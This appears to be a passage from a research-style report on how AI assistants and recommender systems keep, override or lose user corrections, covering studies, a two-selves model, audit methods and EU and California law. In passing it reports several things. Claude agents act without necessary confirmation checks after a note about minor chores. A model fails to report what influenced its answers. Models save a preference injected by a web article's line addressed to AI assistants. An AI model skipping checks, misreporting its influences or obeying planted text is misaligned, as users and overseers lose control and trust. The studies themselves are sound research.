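### "Not at work"

Many corrections apply only in some settings. A user may want running tips in private chats but not in a work project, or coffee suggestions in the morning but not in the evening. A system that stores such a correction without its setting will apply it too broadly, which may be why LangMem scored so low on conditional preferences in the MemConflict tests.

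TEPA's preference test uses a key that combines the preference with its context, so "coffee, morning" and "coffee, evening" are separate entries that don't conflict. The scope field in the composite procedure does the same. This makes storage easy, but the assistant still has to work out which setting applies. That is clear from a work account or project, but harder to tell from a question about running shoes at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday.

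When the assistant can't tell what setting it is in, the safer choice depends on the correction. If the user has asked it not to mention something, as in "don't bring up my health at work", it can stay silent on the subject unless it has good evidence that the chat is private. A wrong guess about a positive preference usually does little damage, and the user can point it out.

Overlapping scopes create a harder problem. Suppose a user once said "no alcohol at work dinners" and now says "I'm drinking wine again". The newer statement is broader, and the user could mean either one to apply at the next work dinner. A rule that always follows the newer statement can't settle this, and neither can one that always follows the narrower statement. Qin and Lu's contest operation suits this case because it would keep both statements and flag the conflict until the user resolves it.

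### Suppressions that store what they suppress

To avoid mentioning someone's divorce, a system needs some record that the topic is off limits. Similarly, blocking a deleted inference from returning requires some record of that inference. A user who wanted the information gone may be dismayed to find it in a list of things the assistant is supposed to ignore.

Developers can limit the exposure by storing the blocked subject as a hash, a scrambled code that identifies a piece of text without displaying it, but a hash matches only the exact wording and would miss "split from her husband." An embedding can match paraphrases but preserves some of the meaning. Developers can also let the filtering software read the blocked subject while keeping it out of the language model's input. The filter removes matching memories before the model receives them, and the model never gets an instruction containing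 the word "divorce" that it might repeat. The filter won't help if the user raises the subject herself, but the assistant may then need to respond to it anyway.

Suppressing a memory also shouldn't be treated as erasing it. *Forget the Lineage* found that after mem0 deleted 20 memories on request, six of the secrets they contained were still in its history database, which keeps the text of deleted memories by design. Qin and Lu warn that their own design has this limitation. Marking an entry as replaced leaves it in the store, so a privacy deletion must also remove the original text, its embeddings and anything derived from it.

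Erasing an inference completely can therefore conflict with preventing the system from making it again. If the system also deletes the block, nothing stops it from repeating the inference the next time the user's behaviour suggests it. A user who withdraws "vegetarian" probably wants the block to stay. Someone who deletes a pregnancy inference may prefer to erase everything, even if the system might infer it again. A good interface would offer both options.

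### When memory files pile up

Corrections and the entries they replace both accumulate in memory. Unless something trims the part the model reads, a correction can end up buried among old notes. Anthropic's report *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) examines this problem in agents that write their own notes. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the report, describes an experiment in which Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for their notes.

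After about 10,000 steps, Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's measure of progress. It had saved nearly everything, and its notes kept going out of date. It once spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine without making a move in the game. The much newer Fable 5 had nine files and four badges. It saved plans and rules it had tested, and left out whatever the screen already showed. Fable 5 is also a far stronger model, so better notes can't explain the whole difference. But a correction is easier to apply in nine files than in 413, where other copies of the old fact may remain.

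Another case shows both the value and the danger of a rebuild. Claude's notes placed a building on the wrong side of a mountain. Claude relied on this note, fell back to an earlier part of the route three times, and never reached the next city. In a second run, a dream compared the notes with the record of the game and corrected the mistake, and Claude got through.

In that case, the old record was right and the note was wrong, but when a preference has changed, the old record may be out of date. A rebuild that treats old chats as authoritative could change the lapsed vegetarian's new note back to "vegetarian" unless it also checks the overrides.

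Assistants also load only a limited amount of memory automatically. At the start of a session, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. An override on line 240 would take effect only if Claude opened the rest of the file. Raising the limit wouldn't fully solve this because, according to Claude Code's documentation, models follow long instruction files less reliably. Overrides should be short and come first in the file, with their history and sources in other files.

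Merging corrections to save space can also lose information. In another of Anthropic's experiments, several agents summarized contract terms in one shared table and overwrote one another's entries. A report based on their work covered only 41 of the 57 facts it should have included. Coverage improved after each contract got its own page, written by a single agent that quoted the terms word for word. A memory system could likewise give each correction its own entry and keep the user's exact words.

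Another drawback of a short list that loads every time is that a mistaken entry affects every session. Developers who use Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* can trace a memory to the session it came from and roll back to an earlier version. But rolling back the file could also undo good corrections made since the mistake. Withdrawing a single override, as in the budget example, would leave the others in place.

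## When should later behaviour count against what the user said?

An override keeps a correction in force until the user changes it, but users sometimes change their minds without telling the system. They also watch things they would rather not. In both cases, the log shows the same return to a subject the user had rejected.

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people express when asked, from revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what people do. A correction is a stated preference, and the dispute is over how much contrary behaviour it should take to override one.

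### The case for behaviour

A rule can outlive its purpose without anyone noticing. Illingworth (2026), in *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, describes telling an AI tool to collect only peer-reviewed work. Much of the most useful material on AI and education then began to appear in preprints and white papers from AI companies. For months, the tool excluded that material because of one forgotten line in a memory file. It never reported an error, because it was following the instruction. The only clue was that colleagues kept emailing papers the tool should have found.

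Protecting that instruction more strictly would only have prolonged the harm. This is one person's account, but the problem is general. *Decision Context* (2026) also warns that an agent that applies a correction where it doesn't fit can do worse than one with no memory.

Users also rarely update what they have said. In 2023 and 2024, the film site MovieLens asked members on its homepage how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that members left 98.8% of the 3.0 million prompts unanswered. If a correction lapses only when the user says so, many outdated corrections will stay in force.

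Defenders of behaviour also argue that people describe their own tastes badly. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted their enjoyment of an event better from a stranger's reaction than from information about the event. But their results mostly suggest otherwise. In 551 cases, a MovieLens member predicted their rating for a film, then rated it at least a day later. These predictions had a correlation of 0.69 with the eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for MovieLens' predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. The trained recommenders were about as good as members at ranking a member's films by preference, and they did as well as people or better on old films with many ratings. The members had chosen which films to watch and rate, so the result may not hold for films they avoided.

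People do less well at listing all their interests than at naming the main one. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the stated interests of 698 news readers with their clicks. The category they clicked most was on their list 77% of the time, but the lists overlapped little with the full set of categories they read most. This is a good reason to let a system add interests a user never mentioned, but a weaker reason to restore one the user rejected, because leaving something off a list is different from asking not to see it.

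People can even learn about themselves from their behaviour. Brown describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realized she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending shows and music with lesbian or bisexual themes. A profile limited to what she had already said about herself might never have led her to consider whether she was bisexual.

### The case for the user's word

Watching something is poor evidence of wanting more of it. In Brown's example, someone who stays on a video for twelve seconds may be enjoying it, hate-watching it or talking to their spouse while it plays. In Meta's study of Instagram, most of the inferred interests that users rejected were based on things they had watched. Users also spent less time on videos about subjects they had asked for, even though they liked more of those videos.

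For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who often engaged with low-quality news posts but said they wanted better ones. The study shows that some people recognize this gap in themselves and don't regard their clicks as their real preference. It can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one.

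Many people also make corrections because they expect to be tempted. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could set limits on their phones that they couldn't easily override. Seventy-eight percent of participants set these limits and kept using them into the final weeks, without being paid to. Someone who suppresses a subject for this reason already knows they are likely to watch it. If the system lifts the suppression when they do, they lose it in the situation they wanted it for.

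A system that overrules users also leaves them without an effective way to object. If watching can outweigh "Not interested", the user can only press the button again, and further watching can outweigh that press too. Keeping a correction the user no longer wants is usually an easier mistake to fix, because the user can remove it. But users can't do this if they have forgotten the correction exists, as Illingworth had.

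### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models the dispute mathematically. It compares a platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope someone will take the bowl away. The host could refill a bowl of salad with less worry.

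In the model, an impulsive self and a reflective self share control of a user who watches one item after another. After each item, there is a probability p that the impulsive self goes straight on to the next one. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self still wants more after each item with probability q, and once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Until then, each item is worth v on average. The time spent on an item would be worth W if the user did something else. If the user opens the app at all, the expected results are:

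items watched = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − p · W / (1 − p)

The first term on each line covers the items the reflective self wants. The second covers the extra items the user watches on impulse, each of which wastes time worth W. The table applies the formulas to three feeds, using the invented values v = 2 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Items watched | Net benefit |
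|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the reflective self's interest longer | 0 | 0.875 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to stop watching | 0.75 | 0.8 | 8 | 2 |

Both changes raise viewing from five items to eight, so a platform that measured only session length would consider them equally successful, even though one makes the user better off and the other makes them worse off. As p rose, engagement would climb steadily. Past about 0.83, the net benefit would become negative, the reflective self would stop opening the app, and engagement would drop to zero.

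The platform in this model makes its mistake even though it wants its users to be happy. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out which kind of content a platform has, for instance by checking whether people are less satisfied after long sessions. A suppression can provide similar information about one subject without a survey, but the platform loses that information if it treats the suppression as equivalent to a few skips.

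The model can't prove that the reflective self's preferences should take priority, because it assumes that they are the real ones. It also assumes that the user's tastes don't change. A person who gave up cooking videos in January may, on reflection, want them back in June, and watching one might be the first sign.

The answer can also depend on when the system asks. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) suggests letting users choose at the outset between an engagement-based recommender and one designed to help them resist temptation. It points out that, in a model with two selves, users would always choose the second, because the self with long-term goals makes that choice. Users asked at midnight, halfway through a video, might choose differently.

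### What Twitter users said they wanted to see

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 users in the United States and collected, for each, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

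Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the ranking to recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than recent political tweets. The ranking's tweets were also 0.47 standard deviations angrier, and more of them were hostile to the other political side. Earlier tests at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking, so time spent was a misleading guide to which political tweets they valued.

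The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person said they most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side, and hostility towards that side stayed about the same. Following what people say can therefore have a social downside too.

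These findings apply to Twitter at that time. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the third feed could draw on only about twenty tweets per person. The study didn't test corrections. Still, the difference between political tweets and the rest suggests that behaviour is a better guide to preferences on some subjects than on others.

### A gambler, a vegetarian and a parent

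Suppose a man who has stopped gambling suppresses betting videos, then watches several late at night for a week. A system that relied on his behaviour would treat this as renewed interest and show him more. He has asked to avoid that risk, even if it is small on TikTok, where betting videos returned in only one of the audit's five runs after "Not interested".

The closest evidence on how people regard such lapses comes from HabitLab, a browser extension that helps people spend less time on sites such as Facebook. *Not Now, Ask Later* (Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein, 2021) followed 1,240 users who had chosen the extension's level of intervention at least 200 times. By the 200th choice, 73% were choosing no intervention, so their behaviour alone would suggest that most had given up.

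In a later study, 644 users could also choose whether the extension should ask again on the next visit or wait an hour, a day or a week. The most common combination was no intervention now, but ask again next visit. Kovacs and colleagues think these users still expected to return to their goal, although some may have just liked the reminder. Few did return to stricter settings, so any such expectation was usually wrong. But they hadn't told the extension to stop asking. Gambling is a more serious problem than Facebook, which strengthens the case for continuing to suppress betting videos in the man's feed, and he can still search for them if he wants to.

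The vegetarian who asks for one steak recipe is an easier case. The assistant should give her the recipe, because her request is clear, but leave her profile unchanged, because she may be cooking for her father. *MAESTRO* (2026) similarly describes an assistant that stores the wishes and constraints users express but doesn't treat merely selecting an option as a preference. *ClawRec* (2026) has scoring rules that reward a system for separating completed one-off tasks, like the recipe request, from lasting interests.

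Current assistants often get this wrong. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which users told AI agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores. Across five Claude models, the agents recorded the request as a standing rule in 69% to 94% of the notes they wrote afterwards. If an assistant treated the steak recipe the same way, the woman could find meat in next week's menus. An assistant that followed a rigid rule could also fail her by refusing the recipe or replacing the steak with tofu.

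In the parent's case, the behaviour belongs to someone else, so the argument that tastes change doesn't apply. A father lends his phone to his daughter, who watches forty cartoons. If he has already suppressed cartoons, keeping the suppression gives the right result even if the system doesn't know who was watching. But he probably hasn't suppressed toy reviews or nursery rhymes, and the system may add those to his profile. Suppressing them afterwards would spoil the feed for his daughter the next time she borrows the phone. It would be better to remove the session from his history or give her a separate profile.

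### Letting behaviour add interests but not cancel suppressions

These cases support a default rule that a system may add a preference based on behaviour, but may restore one the user has suppressed only if the user agrees. Meta's system applies a version of this rule to Instagram's interest list. The rule protects the gambler and lets the news readers' profiles include interests they didn't think to list.

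The rule has two drawbacks. New interests can bring back a rejected subject in a slightly different form, such as poker strategy for the man who suppressed betting. Outdated suppressions also stay in place, so the rule would not have helped Illingworth.

Letting behaviour cancel the rule might not have helped Illingworth either. The tool never showed any preprints, so there were none to click on. A strict filter removes the evidence that could show it is out of date. To get that evidence, the tool would have had to look elsewhere, such as at the papers colleagues were emailing, or occasionally list a few items it had left out. A short list of exclusions would be harmless in a bibliography, but showing the gambler even one betting video would break the promise.

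### Expiry dates

An expiry date would have ended the peer-review rule without requiring evidence. But it would also end the gambler's suppression on a date he had probably forgotten. A review date is safer because the correction stays in force while the system asks whether the user still wants it.

A simulation using real answers from HabitLab users gives some evidence of how quickly a stated choice goes out of date. Kovacs and colleagues predicted that each user would repeat their last recorded choice. The prediction was right 94.7% of the time if HabitLab asked at most once a day, and 92.8% if it asked at most once a week. So asking again each week would have added little over a short period. These figures don't show whether a year-old correction still holds, and a preference about diet may last much longer than a choice about the next visit to Facebook.

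Frequent reviews also generate many questions. A user with twenty suppressions, each reviewed every 30 days, would get about 240 questions a year. If she responded at the rate MovieLens members did, she would answer about three of them. How the system treats unanswered questions would then matter more than the questions. Most of her suppressions would disappear if the system removed the ones she didn't confirm, while keeping them would leave most of the outdated ones in place.

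### Asking before reversing an edit

A system can ask less often if it waits for a reason, such as several weeks of renewed watching. The experiments suggest that people tolerate a moderate number of questions. In another HabitLab study, Kovacs and colleagues randomly assigned 1,108 users to see a question about their settings on every visit, half of visits, a quarter of visits or none. At any given time, users who saw it on a quarter of visits were 22% less likely to abandon the extension than those who saw it on every visit. Abandonment did not differ significantly between users who never saw the question and those who always did. Answering took a median of 1.55 seconds.

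Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested asking users questions inside the feed. For ten days, 15 people used YouTube Shorts with a browser extension that let them describe what they wanted to see. For eight of them, it also asked occasional questions while they scrolled. Those eight refined their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the seven who had to remember to do it themselves, and the two groups found the extension about equally easy to use. Content that people wanted made up 49.3% of the feed with questions and 20.3% without. However, the version with questions also automatically inserted videos and sent YouTube simulated viewing signals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the questions. The researchers call their results suggestive because the groups were small.

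Reviewing changes to an assistant's memory need not feel like much work either. In a study of 132 people using coding agents (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *MemoSync*), participants who reviewed and edited what the agent remembered reported no more workload than those using simpler memory systems. But people building software have a good reason to check their tools, and someone scrolling through videos on a bus may have less patience for it.

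The assistant also has to recognize when to ask the user. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, gave models 70 test cases and had them choose between storing something, using it once, checking an outside source and asking the user. Asking was the right choice in twelve cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognized between six and eight of those, depending on its instructions, while a much smaller Qwen model recognized at most four. Twelve cases are too few for a precise comparison, but neither model reliably recognized when to ask.

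When users tire of questions and ask for fewer, an assistant may also stop asking the ones that matter. In simulated high-stakes tasks, Liang and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without a necessary check in 66% to 81% of cases when it had a note that the user didn't want to confirm minor chores, compared with less than 1% without the note. An assistant told to stop asking about recipes might similarly reverse a correction about someone's health without asking. A request for fewer questions should therefore apply only to the subject that prompted it.

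### Stricter protection for sensitive topics

The harm from a mistake can determine how much evidence a reversal requires. Let r be the probability that the user has changed their mind. Let B be the benefit of lifting a correction they no longer want, and H the harm of lifting one they still want. Lifting it without asking does more good than harm on average only if:

r > H / (H + B)

For cooking videos, H and B might be about equal, so the system would need more than 50% confidence. For the gambler, H might be 19 times B, which raises the threshold to 95%. A week of late-night betting videos can't provide that much confidence, because a relapse would look the same. Even when the threshold is low, asking can be better than guessing if the question is less of a nuisance than a wrong guess.

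It is hard to decide which corrections are sensitive. If a platform gave extra protection to a fixed list of subjects, such as gambling, alcohol and weight loss, it would miss cooking, which may be the subject that matters most to someone recovering from an eating disorder. To protect her automatically, the platform would have to infer that she has the disorder, and she may want that even less than she wants to see cooking videos.

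She could instead lock the correction herself, without giving a reason. None of these studies tested such a lock, and it would have drawbacks. Many users would never find it, and a forgotten lock could do the same unnoticed damage as the peer-review rule. Users would also need a way to undo the lock that doesn't depend on a decision made in a weak moment. If the gambler asked to unlock betting videos at two in the morning, the system could wait until the next afternoon and ask him to confirm.

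## How can a user check that a correction still holds, and what does the law require?

A user who corrects a system, or even locks the correction, still has to check whether the system follows it. Most apps provide a page listing what they have stored, but the user would also need to know where each entry came from and whether it affected a particular answer or recommendation.

### A stored entry and its effect on an answer

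If ChatGPT's memory summary now lists the man from the earlier example as a meat eater, ChatGPT has saved his correction. But the summary is incomplete, and an old recipe chat could still lead ChatGPT to suggest a week of tofu meals. Participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) complained that they couldn't see how memories were used. One said the system announces an updated memory but "won't tell you which memory was used".

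ChatGPT users can now check some of what shaped a reply in a Sources list, which may appear below replies that used personal context. The list can include past chats, saved memories, files and emails, and users can mark a source as not relevant. OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor that shaped the reply. If the man finds an old tofu chat there, he has a good lead, but its absence doesn't prove that the chat had no effect.

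A memory's effect is especially hard to notice when it makes the AI leave something out of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions. When the stored memories included "Prefers short, simple answers", the share of answers that omitted a critical point rose from 4–16% to 12–64%, depending on the model. Of these incomplete answers, 78–96% gave no sign that anything was missing.

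### Why asking the assistant is weak evidence

Users can also ask an assistant what it remembers about them. If it still describes the man as vegetarian, the correction has failed. A correct answer is weaker evidence that the correction holds, because a model can state a fact correctly and then fail to use it, as Gemini 3.1 Pro often did in the STALE tests.

*The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) found a similar gap in 12 models that were given three facts about each of 150 invented users. The models made errors in only 0.7% to 4.6% of their inferences when asked to list what they could infer and cite the evidence. But when they used the same facts for tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the user's apartment, 35% to 49% of their claims about the user lacked adequate support. Some of these tasks practically require invention, because three unrelated facts aren't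 enough to describe an apartment, but even for gifts the figure was 27%. A model's careful answer to a direct question is therefore a poor guide to what it will assume later.

Models are also unreliable at reporting what influenced them. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to report what influenced its answers, and checked those reports by comparing answers with and without a given piece of information. The model failed to mention 17% of the user suggestions that had influenced its answers, and 72% of the influential notes in its system prompt, the text that software supplies before the conversation. Assistants' memories often reach the model through the system prompt. Larger models may do better, but a reply of "I didn't use your old diet" is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

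An assistant's silence also doesn't prove that it has erased something. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) removed individual exchanges from the working memory of Gemma 3 models. The edited models revealed fewer deleted answers than models that had only been told to forget. But a specialized attack could still distinguish an edited memory from one that had never contained the exchange.

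### What a useful display would show

The most useful addition to a list of memories would be the source beside each entry. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,050 memories from ChatGPT users who had obtained their data under EU privacy law and donated it. Only 4% of the memories followed a detectable request to remember, forget or otherwise change something. A language model classified 77% as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as logical inferences and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of that 9% may have come from uploaded files that the model couldn't read.

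In one case, a user wrote "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana". The user might have wanted a present for someone else. If ChatGPT showed the request beside the memory, the user could spot such a mistake at once. The researchers could trace each memory to the message that triggered it, so the exported data already contained the information needed for this display.

Recording the source of a saved preference can also expose one that the user never expressed. Cahyono had five models summarize a web article containing one line addressed to AI assistants. Two of them saved a preference for very short answers with no warnings in every test, as if it were the user's own. The entry "prefers short answers" would look harmless unless it were labelled "from a news article".

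A dated log would help users find out when a correction failed. It should include the system's own rewrites as well as the user's edits. For the man, it might read:

- **2 December:** You changed "vegetarian" to "eats meat".
- **9 December:** The system rebuilt your summary and kept your edit.
- **16 December:** The system added "prefers plant-based dinners", based on 12 old chats.

The last line would show him the problem before he got another week of chickpeas. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a memory design that could support such a log because it can look up what was true on an earlier date. The design also accepts an update only if the update's source is at least as trusted as the current value's source. Qin and Lu's prototype, described earlier, has no such rule.

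Logging how memories influenced an answer requires more detail. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording the request, the memories retrieved, their sources, whether they were still valid, and which parts of the answer each one affected. If a memory later proves wrong, developers can find the answers and other memories that depended on it.

When a new inference conflicts with an override, the system could hold the inference back and notify the user. The woman who suppressed cooking might see "You watched 14 cooking videos this month. Your setting is still 'none'." She would know the setting still applied and could change it if she wanted.

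### Showing the effect before the click

Before she confirmed the suppression, a preview could show which videos would leave her feed. The best evidence on previews comes from *The Impact of More Transparent Interfaces on Behavior in Personalized Recommendation* (Schnabel, Amershi and colleagues, 2020). The researchers, from Microsoft and Cornell, built a news site with 684 articles and gave people five minutes to compile a reading list for a flight. A panel beside the articles showed four recommendations, which could change when a participant liked an article.

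The researchers varied when the panel changed. In one version, it showed a preview when the participant moved the pointer over the like button. In others, it changed immediately after a click, after every three likes, or never. They also varied whether the panel highlighted new recommendations and greyed out those about to disappear.

Eleven employees of a large technology company tried several versions in a lab. Eight liked the preview best, nine liked the delayed updates least, and nine preferred highlighted changes. Some found the greyed-out articles distracting, and one said they "made me panic a bit".

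Another 567 people each used one version online. Those who saw previews were less likely to click "like" after hovering over it, but more likely to use the new recommendations when they did click. Those whose updates were delayed clicked "like" an average of 7.5 or 8.5 times, depending on the highlighting, compared with about 4.8 times when updates were immediate or absent. Lab participants said they kept clicking to make the recommendations change, so a company that measured only likes could mistake frustration for enthusiasm.

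People who press "Not interested" and see no change may behave similarly, although the study didn't test rejections. A preview could also reveal that a topic setting is too broad, as with TikTok's "Food & Drinks" category. But a preview can show only the immediate effect, and the study, which lasted minutes, can't show whether a correction lasts. Schnabel and colleagues cite earlier research in which feedback controls made people more satisfied even when the controls did nothing, so a platform can't use satisfaction with a control as proof that it works.

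### Checking an interest against the user's history

Showing the source of an entry is only useful if the source supports it. *GISTBench*, a benchmark from Meta (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026), tests whether language models can infer interests that a user's history supports. The model receives the history, up to 100 events at a time, and must cite specific items for each interest it proposes. A second model removes irrelevant citations, and a fixed rule checks those that remain.

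An interest passes if the cited items include two deliberate positive actions, such as likes, or three passive ones, such as long watches. It also passes with one deliberate action and two passive ones. But it fails if the cited items include more than three skips or more than two dislikes. The rule counts only cited items, so a model could support "cooking" by citing three finished videos and leaving out forty the user skipped.

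On Meta's dataset, which combines the activity of similar users to protect their privacy, models missed many interests. About 82% of the interest categories DeepSeek-R1 proposed passed the check, but they covered only 44% of the categories that at least one tested model could support. The corresponding figures were 68% and 54% for GPT-5, and 50% and 49% for Claude 4.6.

The researchers also compared eight models' proposals with interests that 593 real users reported in a survey. Between 43% and 62% of the proposals matched, depending on the model. Models that scored higher on the benchmark also tended to match the survey better, with a rank correlation of 0.67, though eight models are too few for a precise estimate.

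GISTBench can help developers check where an inferred interest came from, but it can't show whether the user still has that interest. Fostiropoulos and colleagues acknowledge that someone who binge-watched cooking videos last month may have since lost interest.

### A check that users can run

Without better displays, users can test the results themselves. This procedure adapts the research methods to one account:

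1. **Record the correction.** Note the date and exact wording, and take a screenshot of the setting or summary. For a feed, count how many of 100 items are on the topic before making the correction.
2. **Test an assistant indirectly.** Open a new chat and ask for a week of dinners. Don't mention the diet or the correction.
3. **Count a feed.** After the correction, count the topic again in the next 100 items, and skip each matching item quickly so that the test doesn't signal interest.
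4. **Repeat after a week and a month.** Use a different indirect question each time, such as a request for a picnic menu.

In ChatGPT, a temporary chat is useful for the second step because it doesn't create or update memories. The user can run the same request in a temporary chat with personalization and in one set to "Unpersonalized", then compare the menus. *ConMem* (2026) similarly tests a memory by comparing answers generated with and without it. The user should also try an ordinary chat at the end, since it may draw on old chats in ways that a temporary one doesn't.

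One good menu is weak evidence that the correction still holds, because replies vary. If the old diet affected 30% of replies, a user who asked once would miss the problem 70% of the time, and asking five times would reduce that to about 17%, assuming the replies were independent.

The mix of videos in a feed also varies by chance. If cooking videos make up 5% of a feed overall, a sample of 100 videos will usually contain between one and nine of them. A rise from five to eight may therefore be chance, but a rise to 25 almost certainly isn't. Real feeds often show similar videos in clusters, so it is safer to repeat the count on several days.

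The later checks matter because a correction can look complete at first. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026) describes a test in which researchers deleted an itinerary from an assistant's memory and confirmed it was gone from the database. After 11 minutes of inactivity, an itinerary entry was back. The researchers had left the original content and conversation in place, so the system could extract the information again.

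### What providers could publish

Individual checks can't show how often corrections fail across a platform. Companies could publish the share of suppressed topics that reappear after 1, 7, 28 and 90 days. Meta's published 28-day results give only the relative improvement from one version of its suppression system to another.

"Reappear" would need a careful definition. Suppose software wrongly labels one video in 1,000 as cooking. A user who sees 1,000 videos in a week would then have a 63% chance of seeing at least one mislabeled as cooking, even if the suppression worked perfectly. Companies should therefore also publish the topic's share of the feed before the correction and at each interval after it.

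They should report separately on users who watched the topic again and users who skipped it. If the topic came back for users who skipped it, that would suggest the correction wore off or a rebuild removed it. The figures should also include a comparison group that made no correction, because some topics become less common anyway. For assistants, the equivalent figures would be the share of corrected facts that return to the stored memory and the share of test replies that still follow the old fact.

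### European privacy law

Neither EU nor California law has a general rule that a corrected inference must stay corrected. Some provisions come close, but they help someone whose profile lists the wrong diet more than someone who is tired of cooking videos.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to inferred preferences when they relate to an identifiable person. Article 15 gives people the right to get a copy of their personal data, and participants in Dash and colleagues' study used it to get their ChatGPT memories. Companies normally have one month to respond. A user could make one request before a correction and another some time after it, then compare the two copies. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, so users may want to check the current rules first.

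Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data corrected. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities finalized in 2018 apply this right to the data behind a profile and to the profile itself. But in one of their examples, a computer system places a patient in a group at high risk of heart disease. That classification isn't necessarily wrong if the patient never becomes ill, because it only described a probability.

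A platform could defend "interested in cooking" in the same way, as a correct prediction of what the woman will watch. "Is vegetarian" is a plainer factual claim, and the man can show that it is wrong. Accuracy also depends on why an organization collected the data, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in *Deldits*, a March 2025 case about gender in an official register. The woman would therefore have a better case if the platform said it kept the profile to show people what they want.

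Article 5 strengthens the argument that a correction must last, because it requires companies to take every reasonable step to keep personal data accurate. If an assistant restored "vegetarian" from old chats, the company would again hold inaccurate data. Courts do not appear to have ruled on how this duty applies to an inference that returns after a correction.

Under Article 21, users can object to further use of their data for a particular purpose, and the company must stop that use if the objection succeeds. The right is absolute for direct marketing, including related profiling. For other uses, it applies when the company relies on its legitimate interests or a public task, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds. If the company relies on consent, the user can withdraw that consent instead. It is unclear whether someone could use Article 21 to block a single inferred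 interest while keeping the rest of a personalized feed.

### A feed choice that Meta had to preserve

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates recommender systems more directly. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to choose one and change it at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling.

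The digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram returned users who had chosen a non-profiled feed to a profiled one when they reopened the app or moved between sections. On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to preserve Dutch users' choice. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) explains that the judges did not accept that moving around the app was a deliberate decision to undo the choice. They also found that making people choose "again and again" was incompatible with Article 27(3).

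Meta introduced the changes in January 2026, though about 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. Meta had withdrawn its challenge to the finding that it broke the DSA, but said it would contest that finding in full proceedings. According to Fabbri, Meta has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, and the European Commission had not issued an official interpretation of Article 27(3) as of late July 2026.

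Of these legal sources, the ruling comes closest to requiring that a user's choice persist despite later behaviour. But it concerned a choice between whole recommender systems, and nobody appears to have tested whether the same reasoning protects a request to suppress a topic. A platform could argue that "less cooking" is only a setting within one system. The woman could choose the non-profiled feed, but she would lose the recommendations she likes. These articles also don't clearly apply to an assistant's private memory of a user.

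### California's right to correct

California's Consumer Privacy Act defines personal information to include inferences that a business uses to build a profile of someone's preferences or characteristics. In 2022 the state's attorney general concluded that people can generally ask to see these inferences, including those a business generated itself, although the business does not have to reveal trade secrets. The right to delete is narrower. It covers information the business collected from the person, so it may not cover the business's own inferences.

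Since 2023, Californians have also been able to ask businesses to correct inaccurate personal information. A business can refuse if, considering all the circumstances, the information is more likely than not accurate. As under the GDPR, the man could show that "vegetarian" is false, but the woman would have to argue that an interest supported by her viewing history is inaccurate because she no longer wants it.

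California's regulations address lasting corrections more explicitly than the GDPR does. Under the version in force since January 2026, a business's compliance with a correction request depends partly on whether it took steps to keep the information corrected. The regulations give the example of a data broker whose later data overwrites a correction. An assistant that reads old chats and restores "vegetarian" creates a similar problem, but regulators would have to decide whether the rule covers a business that repeats its own inference. A user can't sue over a failed correction under this law, so the man would have to complain to the state's privacy agency or attorney general.
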